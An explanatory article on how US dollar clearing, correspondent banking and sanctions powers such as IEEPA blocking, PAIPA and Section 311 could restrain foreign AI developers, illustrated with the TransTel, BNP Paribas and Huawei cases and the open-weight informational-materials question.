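# Dollar clearing and US financial sanctions as a restraint on foreign AI developers

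## How does a dollar payment between two foreign companies come under US control?

Financial sanctions are legal restrictions on who may hold, send or receive money. The United States uses them more than any other country, and its sanctions reach abroad largely because companies all over the world pay each other in dollars. Most of those payments pass through banks in the United States, which must obey US law, so the US Treasury can stop a payment between two companies that have never done business in America. Foreign developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also pay and earn dollars, so the United States might be able to use the same power to slow them down, deter them or make them follow a rule.

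AI developers spend the most on specialised chips, computing time in data centres equipped with them, and staff. Some developers sell access to their models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download and run, usually without paying the developer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which costs much less than building the same abilities from scratch.

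### Accounts, messages and settlement

A dollar in a bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer. A bank in Beijing can owe its customers dollars, but to pay the customer of a bank in Kuala Lumpur, it needs a third place where both banks can access dollars. Correspondent accounts provide that place. A bank holds one at another bank, usually abroad, so that it can make payments in that country's currency. For dollars, the other bank is usually in New York.

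This arrangement is separate from SWIFT, though people often confuse the two. SWIFT is a Belgian-based cooperative whose network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, according to its *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), but it doesn't move money. A bank cut off from SWIFT can still send instructions by some clumsier means if it keeps its correspondent accounts. Without those accounts, it has no dollars in New York to transfer.

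Dollar clearing is the final settlement of dollar payments between banks, and it happens mostly on two systems in the United States, Fedwire and CHIPS. Fedwire is run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each transfer immediately moves a balance from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve to another's. Fedwire transfers averaged more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to a Federal Reserve release that Business Wire carried in July 2025. CHIPS is owned by a group of large banks and operated by The Clearing House, and only 42 institutions take part directly. Its software matches payments going in opposite directions and releases them together, so a bank can send far more in a day than the cash it has set aside. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* puts the daily average at $2.01 trillion in 2025 and $2.21 trillion in the first four months of 2026.

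Those totals are a poor measure of how much foreign trade is paid for through New York, because they combine domestic and cross-border payments. The operator of CHIPS told Payments Dive (2026) that the network handles large payments of both kinds.

### A payment of $40 million

Suppose that an AI company in Beijing has rented computing time from a data-centre operator in Malaysia and owes it $40 million. The company banks with China Merchants Bank, which keeps a correspondent account at Citibank in New York. The operator banks with Maybank in Kuala Lumpur, which keeps one at JPMorgan Chase in New York. (The choice of banks is only for illustration, and large banks often have several such accounts.) The payment then runs like this:

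1. The company tells China Merchants Bank to pay. The bank takes $40 million off the company's dollar balance in Beijing. No money has gone anywhere yet; the bank just owes its customer less.
2. China Merchants Bank sends Citibank a SWIFT message with the amount, the payer, the payee and the payee's bank, and asks Citibank to pay out of its account.
3. Citibank compares the names with US sanctions lists. If it finds no match, it takes $40 million off China Merchants Bank's balance. Here the payment enters New York, and US jurisdiction.
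4. Citibank pays JPMorgan Chase over CHIPS or Fedwire. The average CHIPS payment in early 2026 was about $3.4 million, so this one is large but hardly exotic.
5. JPMorgan Chase checks the names again, adds $40 million to Maybank's balance and tells Maybank so.
6. Maybank adds $40 million to the operator's balance in Kuala Lumpur.

The money is in New York throughout the payment, so it is a little misleading to say that it "travels" through the city. It starts as part of China Merchants Bank's balance at Citibank and ends as part of Maybank's balance at JPMorgan Chase. In Beijing and Kuala Lumpur, the only change is how much the two banks owe their customers.

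China Merchants Bank could also send the full payment details straight to Maybank and pass only a covering payment between the banks through New York. Before 2009, the message for the covering payment often named only the banks, so the New York banks could not tell whose money they were handling. The message format banks have used since then also names the payer and payee. Using its own New York branch would not avoid US control either, because US sanctions law treats a foreign bank's US branch as a US person.

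### What happens when a name is on the list

The main list Citibank checks in the third step is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury, keeps the list. A listing freezes the target's property under US jurisdiction and bans US persons from dealing with the target.

If the Beijing company is on the list, Citibank must block the payment, which is harsher than rejecting it because the money isn't returned. Citibank moves the $40 million into a separate interest-bearing account, reports the block to OFAC within ten business days, and may release the money only with OFAC's permission. The Beijing company loses the use of the money, which may stay in New York for years, and the Malaysian operator isn't paid. The result is the same if the operator is the one on the list.

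Listing a bank has much wider effects than listing a company. If OFAC lists China Merchants Bank itself, Citibank freezes the bank's entire correspondent account, and all of China Merchants' customers lose that route to the dollar, including businesses unrelated to AI, such as shoe exporters.

In practice, a payment for a listed company seldom gets as far as New York, because China Merchants Bank and Maybank also check names to protect their own dollar accounts. Private firms thus do much of the US government's enforcement at their own expense. Steele, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury from 2021 to 2024, calls this a public-private partnership in *Financial Statecraft* (2026) and says it moves the burden of sanctions from the state to banks. Saravalle goes further in *Recasting Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering* (2022), arguing that sanctions are best understood as financial regulation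 with foreign reach. A sanction's first effect is to change the compliance rules inside banks, whatever its foreign policy goal, and banks are so used to supervision that they respond even to guidance that does not bind them.

So far the example has involved only primary sanctions, which apply to US persons and to any transaction with a US link, such as a payment cleared in New York. Foreigners can violate them too, because the main US sanctions statute makes it an offence to cause someone else to break the rules. A foreign company does this if it gets a forbidden payment through Citibank undetected.

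Secondary sanctions are penalties that the United States threatens to impose on foreigners for dealing with a target, even when the deal has no US link. Suppose the listed Beijing company pays the operator in Malaysian ringgit, from one Maybank account to another, so that no American bank handles the payment. The United States could still warn Maybank that it will lose its account at JPMorgan Chase if it keeps the company as a customer. Maybank would then have to weigh one customer against its whole dollar business. The threat works only because Maybank needs access to the dollar system, even though this payment doesn't use it.

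### Dollars that stay out of New York

Some dollar payments never reach the United States. The simplest case is a payment within one bank. If the Malaysian operator also had a dollar account at China Merchants Bank, the bank could take $40 million off one balance and add it to the other, and no correspondent would see anything. (There is a similar shortcut inside New York. If both foreign banks kept accounts at Citibank, Citibank could settle the payment on its own books without CHIPS or Fedwire. Legally this changes nothing, since a US bank still handles the money.)

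Hong Kong has a local system for clearing dollars, called USD CHATS. It has run since August 2000, and banks in Hong Kong have a right to use it, while other financial institutions need case-by-case approval, according to *Payment Systems* by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's central banking institution. The HKMA appointed the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation (HSBC) to settle the payments. Each direct member has a dollar account at HSBC, which settles a payment by reducing one member's balance and raising another's. If China Merchants Bank and Maybank both took part through Hong Kong branches, the $40 million could go from one to the other during the Hong Kong working day. A link to RENTAS, Malaysia's interbank system, also lets banks exchange dollars for ringgit with both sides of the trade settling at the same moment.

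Details in HSBC and HKICL's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2024) suggest that Hong Kong's dollar clearing system is not a reliable way around New York. Every payment goes through sanctions screening before HKICL's computers settle it. HSBC also owns a US bank and clears dollars in New York, which gives it strong reasons of its own to respect the SDN List. The system is also small. It settled an average of $59.8 billion a day in 2023, about a thirtieth of what CHIPS carried.

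Even if a bank with no American business to lose replaced HSBC, the Hong Kong system would still depend on banks in the United States. A dollar balance at HSBC in Hong Kong is a promise by HSBC to pay dollars. Other banks accept it at full value because they can turn it into a balance in the United States whenever they like. Members routinely move money into and out of their Hong Kong accounts through their US correspondents. Neither HSBC nor the HKMA can issue Federal Reserve dollars.

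A group of offshore banks could probably settle dollar payments among themselves for some time. As long as each bank receives about as many dollars as it pays out, it has little need to get more from New York. HSBC also lends dollars to members during the day, and the security it accepts includes Hong Kong government paper and some dollar bonds of the Chinese finance ministry as well as US government bonds. The arrangement would come under strain if one bank paid out more than it received for weeks, or if a supplier wanted to spend its dollars outside the group. Someone would then have to deliver dollars that the rest of the world accepts, and a bank without US correspondents would have to find another bank willing to risk its own US correspondent relationships.

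Saravalle argues from this that the United States can regulate dollar business beyond its borders, because financial firms can move their offices but cannot fully leave the dollar system. Saravalle presents this as an exception to the legal scholar Anu Bradford's earlier argument that no country can regulate capital beyond its borders, because capital moves to places with looser rules. The Hong Kong arrangements fit Saravalle's claim rather well.

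Cash avoids banks, but $40 million in hundred-dollar notes weighs around 400 kilograms. Dollar stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for dollars. Users can transfer them without a correspondent bank, but the issuer has to keep its reserves somewhere and can often freeze tokens.

### How much business uses dollars

A company could avoid this by not using dollars, so it matters how widely they are used. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveys currency trading every three years, most recently in *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). SWIFT publishes monthly currency shares for the messages on its network. The newest payment figures, for October 2026, appear in *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti on the euro's share falling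 to a record low.

| Measure | Dollar | Euro | Yuan | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-exchange trades with the currency on one side | 89.2% | 28.9% | 8.5% | April 2025 | BIS |
| Trade finance over SWIFT, by value | 82.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% | May 2026 | SWIFT |
| Payments over SWIFT, by value | 51.3% | 20.8% | 2.95% | October 2026 | RIA Novosti |
| The same without payments inside the eurozone | 59.1% | 13.9% | 2.2% | May 2026 | SWIFT |

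The rows measure different things. Every currency trade has two sides, so the shares in the first row add up to 200%, with 89.2% for the dollar and 110.8% for all other currencies. The dollar's share is so high partly because a bank that wants to exchange ringgit for another small currency will often buy dollars first. The ten most traded currency pairs all include the dollar, in a market that turned over $9.6 trillion a day. A contract priced in another currency can therefore still lead to a dollar trade.

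Trade finance covers instruments such as letters of credit, which banks use to guarantee payment for goods. It is more relevant to a shipment of servers than to a monthly bill for computing time. The dollar's share of ordinary payments is lower, at around half. The fourth row is the better guide to business between countries because it excludes payments such as those a German company makes to a French one in euros.

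The dollar has recently gained share in trade finance on SWIFT. SWIFT's *RMB Tracker* (2025) put the dollar's share at 79.6% in October 2025 and the yuan's at 8.5%. By May 2026, the dollar's share had risen by almost three percentage points and the yuan's had fallen by one and a half. But SWIFT counts only its own messages and warns that its figures are not complete market statistics. A company that leaves the dollar because of sanctions may well leave SWIFT too. China's own system for clearing yuan payments had a record daily volume in August 2026, after the Iran war had led sanctioned companies to look for other payment routes, though *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* (Hoffman, 2026) still describes the gain as small.

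## What powers can Washington use against a foreign company and its banks?

Putting a company on the SDN List would stop the $40 million payment from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, but Washington also has milder tools and one harsher one. The table orders five of Washington's tools by how much they interfere with money, not by how much they harm the company. An AI developer that needs American-designed chips and holds few dollars could lose more from being put on the Entity List, financially the mildest of the five, than from an asset freeze.

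| Tool | Who must obey | What it forbids | Does Citibank still make the $40 million payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone handling goods or technology under US export rules | Supplying the company without a licence | Yes, unless it knows of an illegal shipment |
| Securities ban | US persons | Trading the company's public shares and bonds | Yes |
| PAIPA sanctions | Mostly US persons and agencies | At least five items from a menu of twelve | Depends on the items |
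| Blocking under IEEPA | US persons, and foreigners whose deals have a US link | All dealings with the company | No, and it holds on to the money |
| Loss of correspondent accounts | US banks | Keeping accounts for the company's bank | No, because the company's bank has no account to pay from |

### Restrictions that leave payments alone

The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a company on the list anything covered by US export rules, including some goods made abroad with American technology. The company keeps its bank accounts and can still pay in dollars, but banks do check the list. In October 2024 the department warned them that knowingly financing an illegal shipment is itself a violation, so they may question a payment to a server supplier when they would not question a payroll transfer.

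The securities ban rests on an executive order of June 2021, which Saravalle cites as an attempt to limit Chinese companies' access to US capital markets. OFAC keeps a separate list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies" in defence and surveillance technology, and US persons may not buy or sell their publicly traded securities. They may still buy the companies' products and lend them money in the ordinary way. SenseTime, a Chinese developer of facial recognition, joined the list in December 2021, just as it was selling shares in Hong Kong. It postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised around $740 million. (Private stakes in start-ups come under separate rules on outbound investment.)

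### The PAIPA menu

PAIPA, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year on foreign individuals and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, and "knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The President must then impose at least five of twelve measures on each company in the report, unless a waiver is in the national interest.

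The effect depends on which five sanctions the president chooses. He could refuse the company export credit from the US Export-Import Bank, oppose loans to it at international lenders, bar it from US government contracts, cap American bank loans to it at $10 million a year and deny visas to its executives. Those five might have little effect on a Chinese AI developer with no business in the United States. But the menu also includes a full asset freeze, a place on the Entity List, and bans on foreign-exchange deals and bank transfers under US jurisdiction. The transfer ban alone would stop the $40 million payment, though Citibank could presumably return the money instead of freezing it.

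The rules for individuals are stricter. The report must also name the chief executive and every director of any company that the President identifies as a thief or as a significant supporter of the theft. The President must freeze the assets of foreign individuals named in the report and ban them from getting visas, unless he waives these sanctions. A company could therefore face only the five mildest measures while its founder, as chief executive, loses all access to dollars.

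Whether PAIPA covers distillation is less clear. Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. Stolen model weights would be a much easier case. A developer might also have an argument if a rival used deceptive prompts to extract its model's hidden reasoning. Washington used PAIPA in 2026, but the law expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

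### Blocking under IEEPA

IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers act behind most US sanctions, lets the President freeze any property under US jurisdiction in which a foreigner has an interest. *Vassiliades v. Blinken* (CounselStack) summarises the act as also covering foreign exchange and certain bank payments. The President first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An executive order then describes the conduct to be punished, and OFAC adds names to the SDN List.

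The emergency requirement is a weak limit in practice. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, and the first dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. One covers malicious cyber activity, including the theft of trade secrets by hacking, so a president might not need to declare a new emergency to freeze the assets of a developer that hacked an American laboratory. The sanctions lists have grown accordingly. Steele cites Treasury figures of 912 designations in 2001 and 9,421 in 2021.

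A freeze also covers companies that don't appear on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds their stakes together, so two listed shareholders with 25% each are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is blocked, even though the listed person's share of B's profits is only a quarter. The rule is based on ownership, not control, so a listed founder with 49% of the shares and all the votes doesn't trigger it.

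This matters for young AI companies with a dominant founder. If PAIPA required a freeze on a chief executive who owned at least half of the company, then under OFAC's usual reading the company would be frozen too, whichever five measures the President had picked for it. Citibank would not find the company's name on the SDN List, so it would have to learn who the shareholders were.

### Cutting off the bank

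Washington has two main ways to take away a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States.

The first power is secondary sanctions, which need a legal basis in each sanctions programme. Congress or the President has to specify which dealings will cause a foreign bank to lose its US accounts. PAIPA covers banks that gave significant financial support to the theft itself, but not banks that merely serve a listed company. Maybank would rarely be giving such support by taking a customer's deposits. Many IEEPA orders go further and let the Treasury list anyone who materially assists a listed company. That would allow a full freeze on Maybank, which would be a drastic response to one customer's business. A president who wanted a credible threat against banks serving AI developers would probably write a new order that took away only the banks' US accounts.

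Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank or a whole country to be of "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then issue a rule that forbids US banks to keep correspondent accounts for the target, though the rule doesn't freeze the target's money. In 2025 the Treasury issued such a rule against Huione Group, a Cambodian company tied to online investment scams, according to Paul, Weiss' *Economic Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Developments* (2026).

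The Treasury often doesn't need to finalize a rule to do a bank serious harm. Saravalle cites a bank in Andorra that the money-laundering label helped drive out of business, and a similar case in Latvia. The Latvian bank, ABLV, began to liquidate itself within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal in February 2018.

Section 311 is poorly suited to AI, because the Treasury has to make a finding about money laundering, and renting computing time isn't money laundering. Congress could instead give the Treasury a similar power over banks that serve certain AI developers, as it did in 2024 for banks linked to opioid trafficking. Paul, Weiss report that the Treasury used that 2024 fentanyl law to cut three Mexican institutions off from the US financial system in 2025.

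### A Singapore company pays in dollars

A foreign company can commit the offence of causing a bank to break US sanctions without being on any sanctions list. CSE Global, a technology group in Singapore, is the standard example. Its subsidiary TransTel had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran and hired other companies, some of them Iranian, to do part of the work. TransTel paid them from a dollar account at a bank in Singapore.

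OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017) describes 104 transfers by TransTel between June 2012 and March 2013, worth $11.1 million in all, that passed through the United States without mentioning Iran. OFAC argued that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to illegally export financial services from the United States to Iran. TransTel agreed to pay $12.03 million, which was more than it had transferred. The maximum penalty was $38.2 million.

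In April 2012 TransTel promised its bank in writing that it would not route any business related to Iran through the bank, and it broke the promise within two months. OFAC counted this against the company, along with its senior managers' knowledge of what it was doing. A company that sent one payment related to Iran by mistake would be in a much better position, although OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

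Lawyers disagree about how new the case was. Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction* calls it the first penalty on a foreign non-financial company whose only link to the United States was settlement in dollars. But a note in *OFAC civil penalty Alma Investment LLC* lists two cases from around 2013 in which OFAC penalised foreign non-banks for causing exports of financial services to Iran. One of those companies never answered OFAC's letters and received the maximum penalty.

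The same theory would apply if the Beijing company were on the SDN List and paid its Malaysian supplier through a shell company with a harmless name. The shell company would cause Citibank to handle a blocked party's money, and so might the supplier if it helped arrange the disguise. But a fine might not deter them. CSE Global needed its dollar accounts and cooperated with the investigation, whereas a company with no US assets could refuse to pay. OFAC's next step would then be to add that company to the SDN List.

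### Why foreign banks obey

Foreign banks have more to lose. Between 2004 and 2012, BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It removed their names from payment messages and used a chain of smaller banks to hide Sudanese payments. A compliance officer warned colleagues in 2005 that this amounted to evading the embargo. In 2014 the bank agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

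BNP's penalty was slightly larger than the sum the bank had moved, and many times larger than any fees it could have earned. Thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer. New York's banking regulator also made BNP suspend dollar clearing through its New York branch for a year in the business lines at the centre of the case. The suspension was partial, but it reminded other banks that regulators could take away their access to dollar clearing. Cyrus Vance Jr., then Manhattan's district attorney, counted seven such bank cases since 2009, with about $12 billion in forfeitures, and said they had changed how all banks do business. Vance had brought the cases and was not a neutral judge, but the bankers' incentives make his claim believable.

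If a bank puts the chance that a customer will lead to a BNP-sized penalty at one in 100,000 a year, the expected cost is about $90,000 a year, before the bank pays anyone to investigate the customer's shareholders under the 50 percent rule. Few mid-sized customers earn a bank that much. The bank may save money by over-complying, which means turning away the customer and everyone like it even if their business is legal.

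The promise that TransTel's bank demanded is probably an example of over-compliance. It covered all business related to Iran, "whether in Singapore or elsewhere", and so would have included payments in Singapore dollars between Asian companies, which primary sanctions did not forbid. Secondary sanctions on Iran were growing at the time, so the bank may have had other reasons for caution. Over-compliance is hard to measure because banks seldom explain why they refused someone, but it makes US sanctions broader than their text. If OFAC listed one Chinese AI developer, its unlisted competitors might soon have trouble opening accounts in Kuala Lumpur or Dubai. Over-compliance also makes sanctions less precise, since banks might still avoid a developer that did what Washington wanted.

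Banks' fear depends partly on enforcement, which has weakened. Paul, Weiss put US penalties and seizures for sanctions and money-laundering violations at about $940 million in 2025, down from $3.55 billion in 2024. A few large cases account for much of each year's total, so it is too early to conclude that banks have become less cautious.

### Can a freeze reach a model that anyone can download?

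IEEPA has an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. The President may not use the law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added the exception in 1988, after officials seized books and magazines from embargoed countries and restricted payments for Cuban publications. In 1994 it extended the protection to any format or medium of transmission. The statute's examples include films, news feeds and CD-ROMs.

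Two courts applied the exception in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to shut down TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, by forbidding American companies to distribute or host it. Three people who earned money from their videos brought the first case, *Marland v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions and that any burden on videos was incidental. The court found that the order regulated videos at least indirectly, because it would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging them.

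Judge Carl Nichols in Washington also blocked the order, but for different reasons (ASIL Insights, 2021). In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (FindLaw), he ruled against it because the government's own documents named Chinese propaganda and the flow of users' data as targets. As an example, he wrote that the government might lawfully close a newspaper for smuggling drugs, but could not use IEEPA to stop the news by forbidding banks to serve the paper.

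Neither case was about AI, so applying the rulings to open-weight models is partly guesswork. If OFAC listed a Chinese developer of such models, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts many of them, would probably have to close the developer's account, because hosting is a service to a blocked party. Under the Pennsylvania court's test, the resulting loss of downloads could make that part of the sanction unlawful. Under Nichols's test, the government would probably win if it was punishing trade-secret theft and lose if it was trying to keep Chinese ideas away from Americans. No appeals court chose between the tests, because the Biden administration withdrew the order in 2021.

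The government would also dispute that model weights are informational materials at all. Weights are a file of numbers, and everyone who downloads them gets the same file. That supports treating them as mass-produced material, which the exception protects under *Amirnazmi*, an earlier appeals case that the Pennsylvania court relied on. The exception does not protect material made to order for one customer. But a model is also a working tool, more like software than a film, and OFAC's rules have long treated some software exports as outside the exception. The case for protecting downloads seems reasonable but far from certain.

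Paid access is much easier to sanction because a company that sells answers from a model on its own servers produces each answer for a particular customer and provides a continuing service. The exception might therefore protect the free file but not the developer's income. It would not help the developer pay for computing time or unfreeze its dollar balance.

IEEPA allows the President to block property, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that code no one can own or control isn't property. OFAC had put Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, on its sanctions list. Part of the service was a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody could change, delete or stop others from using. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

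Open weights are similar in that a developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. But most developers keep the copyright in their models and publish them under a licence, so they may still have the "interest" that IEEPA requires. The decision also binds federal courts in only three states. It doesn't protect the people who write the code, and OFAC had listed one of Tornado Cash's founders separately in 2023. These cases make it doubtful that IEEPA can remove a published model from circulation, but they do little to stop OFAC from freezing the developer's assets, which would make it harder to fund the next model.

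Congress could avoid the informational-materials exception by passing a new law, as it did to force a sale of TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but the First Amendment would still apply to a new one. American advocates who had to stop advising the International Criminal Court challenged the sanctions on it, and a court found in 2025 that the sanctions likely violated the First Amendment, according to an article from the ASU College of Law. American researchers who work with a listed AI laboratory might bring a similar claim.

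### The tariff case

Smith and Toussaint (2026) warned in *Tariffs and sanctions* that a Supreme Court ruling against President Trump's tariffs could unsettle sanctions too, because both relied on IEEPA. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The Supreme Court's ruling against IEEPA tariffs left the blocking power intact. The majority argued that a tariff is a tax, and that none of the nine verbs in the relevant part of IEEPA, such as "regulate", "nullify" and "prohibit", includes a power to tax. It gave prohibiting transactions with foreign targets as an example of what the verbs do cover, which makes ordinary sanctions look safer, if anything. Cleary Gottlieb, in *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), also expects most IEEPA sanctions to remain in place.

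More inventive uses of IEEPA carry some legal risk. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of great economic or political importance. They rejected exceptions for emergency laws and for tariffs' effects on foreign affairs, and noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs. Cleary Gottlieb thinks this could invite challenges to other national-security programmes, though it expects judges to remain deferential. Freezing a company's assets for theft has decades of precedent, but using IEEPA to set general rules for how foreigners train AI models would have much less and would be easier to challenge in court.

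### The objection from international law

Other governments object that the United States has no right to regulate dealings between foreigners abroad. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do, and sometimes conduct abroad that threatens its security or has substantial effects at home. TransTel's payments passed through New York, so the United States can cite a service that banks performed on its territory. Critics reply that this is a weak basis for controlling a Singapore company's work in Iran.

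Secondary sanctions lack even that connection. The Beijing company's payment in ringgit, for instance, may be legal in both China and Malaysia. The European Union has called such claims of jurisdiction unlawful since 1996, when it adopted a Blocking Statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. UN experts urged the EU to use the statute to protect officials of the International Criminal Court, according to the ASU College of Law article. China has similar blocking rules.

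The United States replies that secondary sanctions don't order foreigners to do anything. Maybank can keep the customer, and the United States can decide who holds accounts at American banks. No general rule of international law requires a state to trade with everyone. The International Court of Justice gave this position some support in 1986, when it declined to treat a US trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, though that embargo restricted America's own trade and did not penalise third countries for trading with Nicaragua.

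The reply is fairly convincing as a defence of closing a bank's account, but less so of freezing the bank's property, which goes beyond refusing to do business with it. It also assumes that Maybank has a real choice, though few international banks could give up the dollar to keep one customer. But even a government with the better legal argument has no obvious court that could make the United States reopen the account. Governments have mostly responded with blocking laws, and a bank that does business in both places may then have to choose which government to disobey.

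## What did the Huawei case show about financial pressure on a technology company?

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips, lost one of its largest international banks in 2017. In 2019 it lost unrestricted access to American suppliers, and in 2020 it lost the foreign factories that made its chips. Because these losses came in different years, its accounts give some idea of how much each one hurt the company.

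### What Huawei told HSBC

Skycom was registered in Hong Kong but did most of its business in Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020), it functioned as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary. In November 2007 Huawei's parent company moved its Skycom shares to a supposedly independent owner that Huawei controlled, and from then on Huawei called Skycom a local business partner. Huawei's internal documents used code names for sanctioned countries, such as "A2" for Iran and "A9" for North Korea.

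HSBC, which handled dollar payments for Huawei, had good reason to worry about Iran. In December 2012 it had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions violations, and US prosecutors had suspended charges against it for five years on condition that it met the terms of the agreement. That winter, news reports linked Huawei to Skycom, a company they also linked to embargoed American equipment.

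Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, asked for a meeting with an HSBC executive and gave a slide presentation on 22 August 2013. According to her slides, Huawei obeyed US sanctions, its dealings with Skycom were "normal business cooperation", and its subsidiaries in sensitive countries would not do business with HSBC. The bank kept Huawei as a customer. Between 2010 and 2014, HSBC and its American subsidiary cleared more than $100 million in Skycom-related payments through the United States. Some were very small for dollar clearing. An earlier US Justice Department indictment lists one of $52,791.08, made four weeks before Meng's presentation.

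Standard Chartered, another British bank, also kept Huawei as a client after Huawei denied the news reports about Iran (MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*). At the 2026 trial, Huawei's lawyers used bank documents to suggest that both banks knew about its Iranian business (Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*). A former HSBC executive testified that Meng's assurances had convinced him the business was legitimate (Law360's *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*). Both accounts could be partly true. A bank that earns good fees from a customer has some reason to accept a reassuring answer, and a written denial protects the bank later.

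### Why prosecutors in New York had a case

Meng was a Chinese executive talking to a British bank in Hong Kong about business in Iran. The link to the United States was dollar clearing. Prosecutors based their sanctions charge on the same theory as the TransTel case. In their fraud charge, they alleged that Huawei's lies led HSBC to keep clearing payments it might otherwise have refused, which exposed HSBC's US subsidiary to legal risk.

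HSBC also cleared euros through subsidiaries in the eurozone. If Skycom had used only euros, prosecutors would have had a much weaker banking case, although they also accused Skycom of employing a US citizen in Iran without a licence.

The legal scholar William Dodge examined the fraud theory under international law in an affidavit for Meng's extradition case (Dodge (2022), in *Dodge affidavit in Meng case*). The theory relies on a long chain of causes, in which a statement made abroad to a foreign bank leads that bank's American subsidiary to clear foreign payments. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Part II* argues that only harmful effects inside the United States could justify jurisdiction in this case, and that it was unclear whether Meng's statements caused any, let alone substantial ones.

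In July 2025, Judge Ann Donnelly in Brooklyn let the charges against Huawei go to trial. According to American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*, she left the question of US law's reach mainly for the trial, but found that the indictment described a domestic fraud, partly because of the American subsidiaries and the dollar clearing. An appeals court could still take a narrower view of that reach.

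### From Meng's arrest to the verdict

Canadian police arrested Meng in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she fought extradition for almost three years. In September 2021 US prosecutors agreed to defer her case, and she returned to China. China freed two Canadians it had detained after her arrest. The prosecutors later dropped the case.

In return, Meng signed a four-page statement that she had lied to a financial institution about Huawei's compliance with sanctions. Donnelly ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors could use the statement against the company because Huawei had adopted it and Meng was still chief financial officer (Reuters' *Huawei CFO Meng’s admissions can be used against company at criminal trial* (2026)). A former FBI agent read it to the jury (MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*).

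On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including sanctions violations, lying to banks, money laundering and theft of trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). It acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, which portrayed the company as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the court will sentence the company in September 2027 and that the penalties could run to billions of dollars.

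Even a $5 billion fine would be only about 4% of Huawei's 2025 revenue. The prosecution took eight years from the first charges to a verdict, which is far too slow to hold back an AI developer that releases new models every few months. Meng's arrest was quicker and probably worried other executives more, at least those who travel to countries that extradite to the United States.

### The banks that left and what replaced them

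HSBC told Huawei in 2017 that it was ending their relationship worldwide because of "risk concerns". No sanction on Huawei required this, and prosecutors had not yet charged the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2018 that Standard Chartered had also stopped offering Huawei new services.

Huawei turned to another international bank, which the indictment doesn't name. The bank's US subsidiary already provided Huawei with banking services, including for US accounts. According to the indictment, Huawei's employees told this bank that Huawei itself was thinking of leaving HSBC because of poor service. The bank expanded its business with Huawei, so the company still had an American bank after HSBC dropped it.

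Huawei also raised more money at home, selling its first bond in mainland China in October 2019 for 3 billion yuan. But it wasn't desperate for lenders, because it had ended 2018 with about 266 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments.

### Why Huawei isn't on the SDN List

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but OFAC has not put it on the SDN List, so American banks may still clear its lawful dollar payments. (The securities ban has covered Huawei since 2021, but its shares don't trade on any exchange.)

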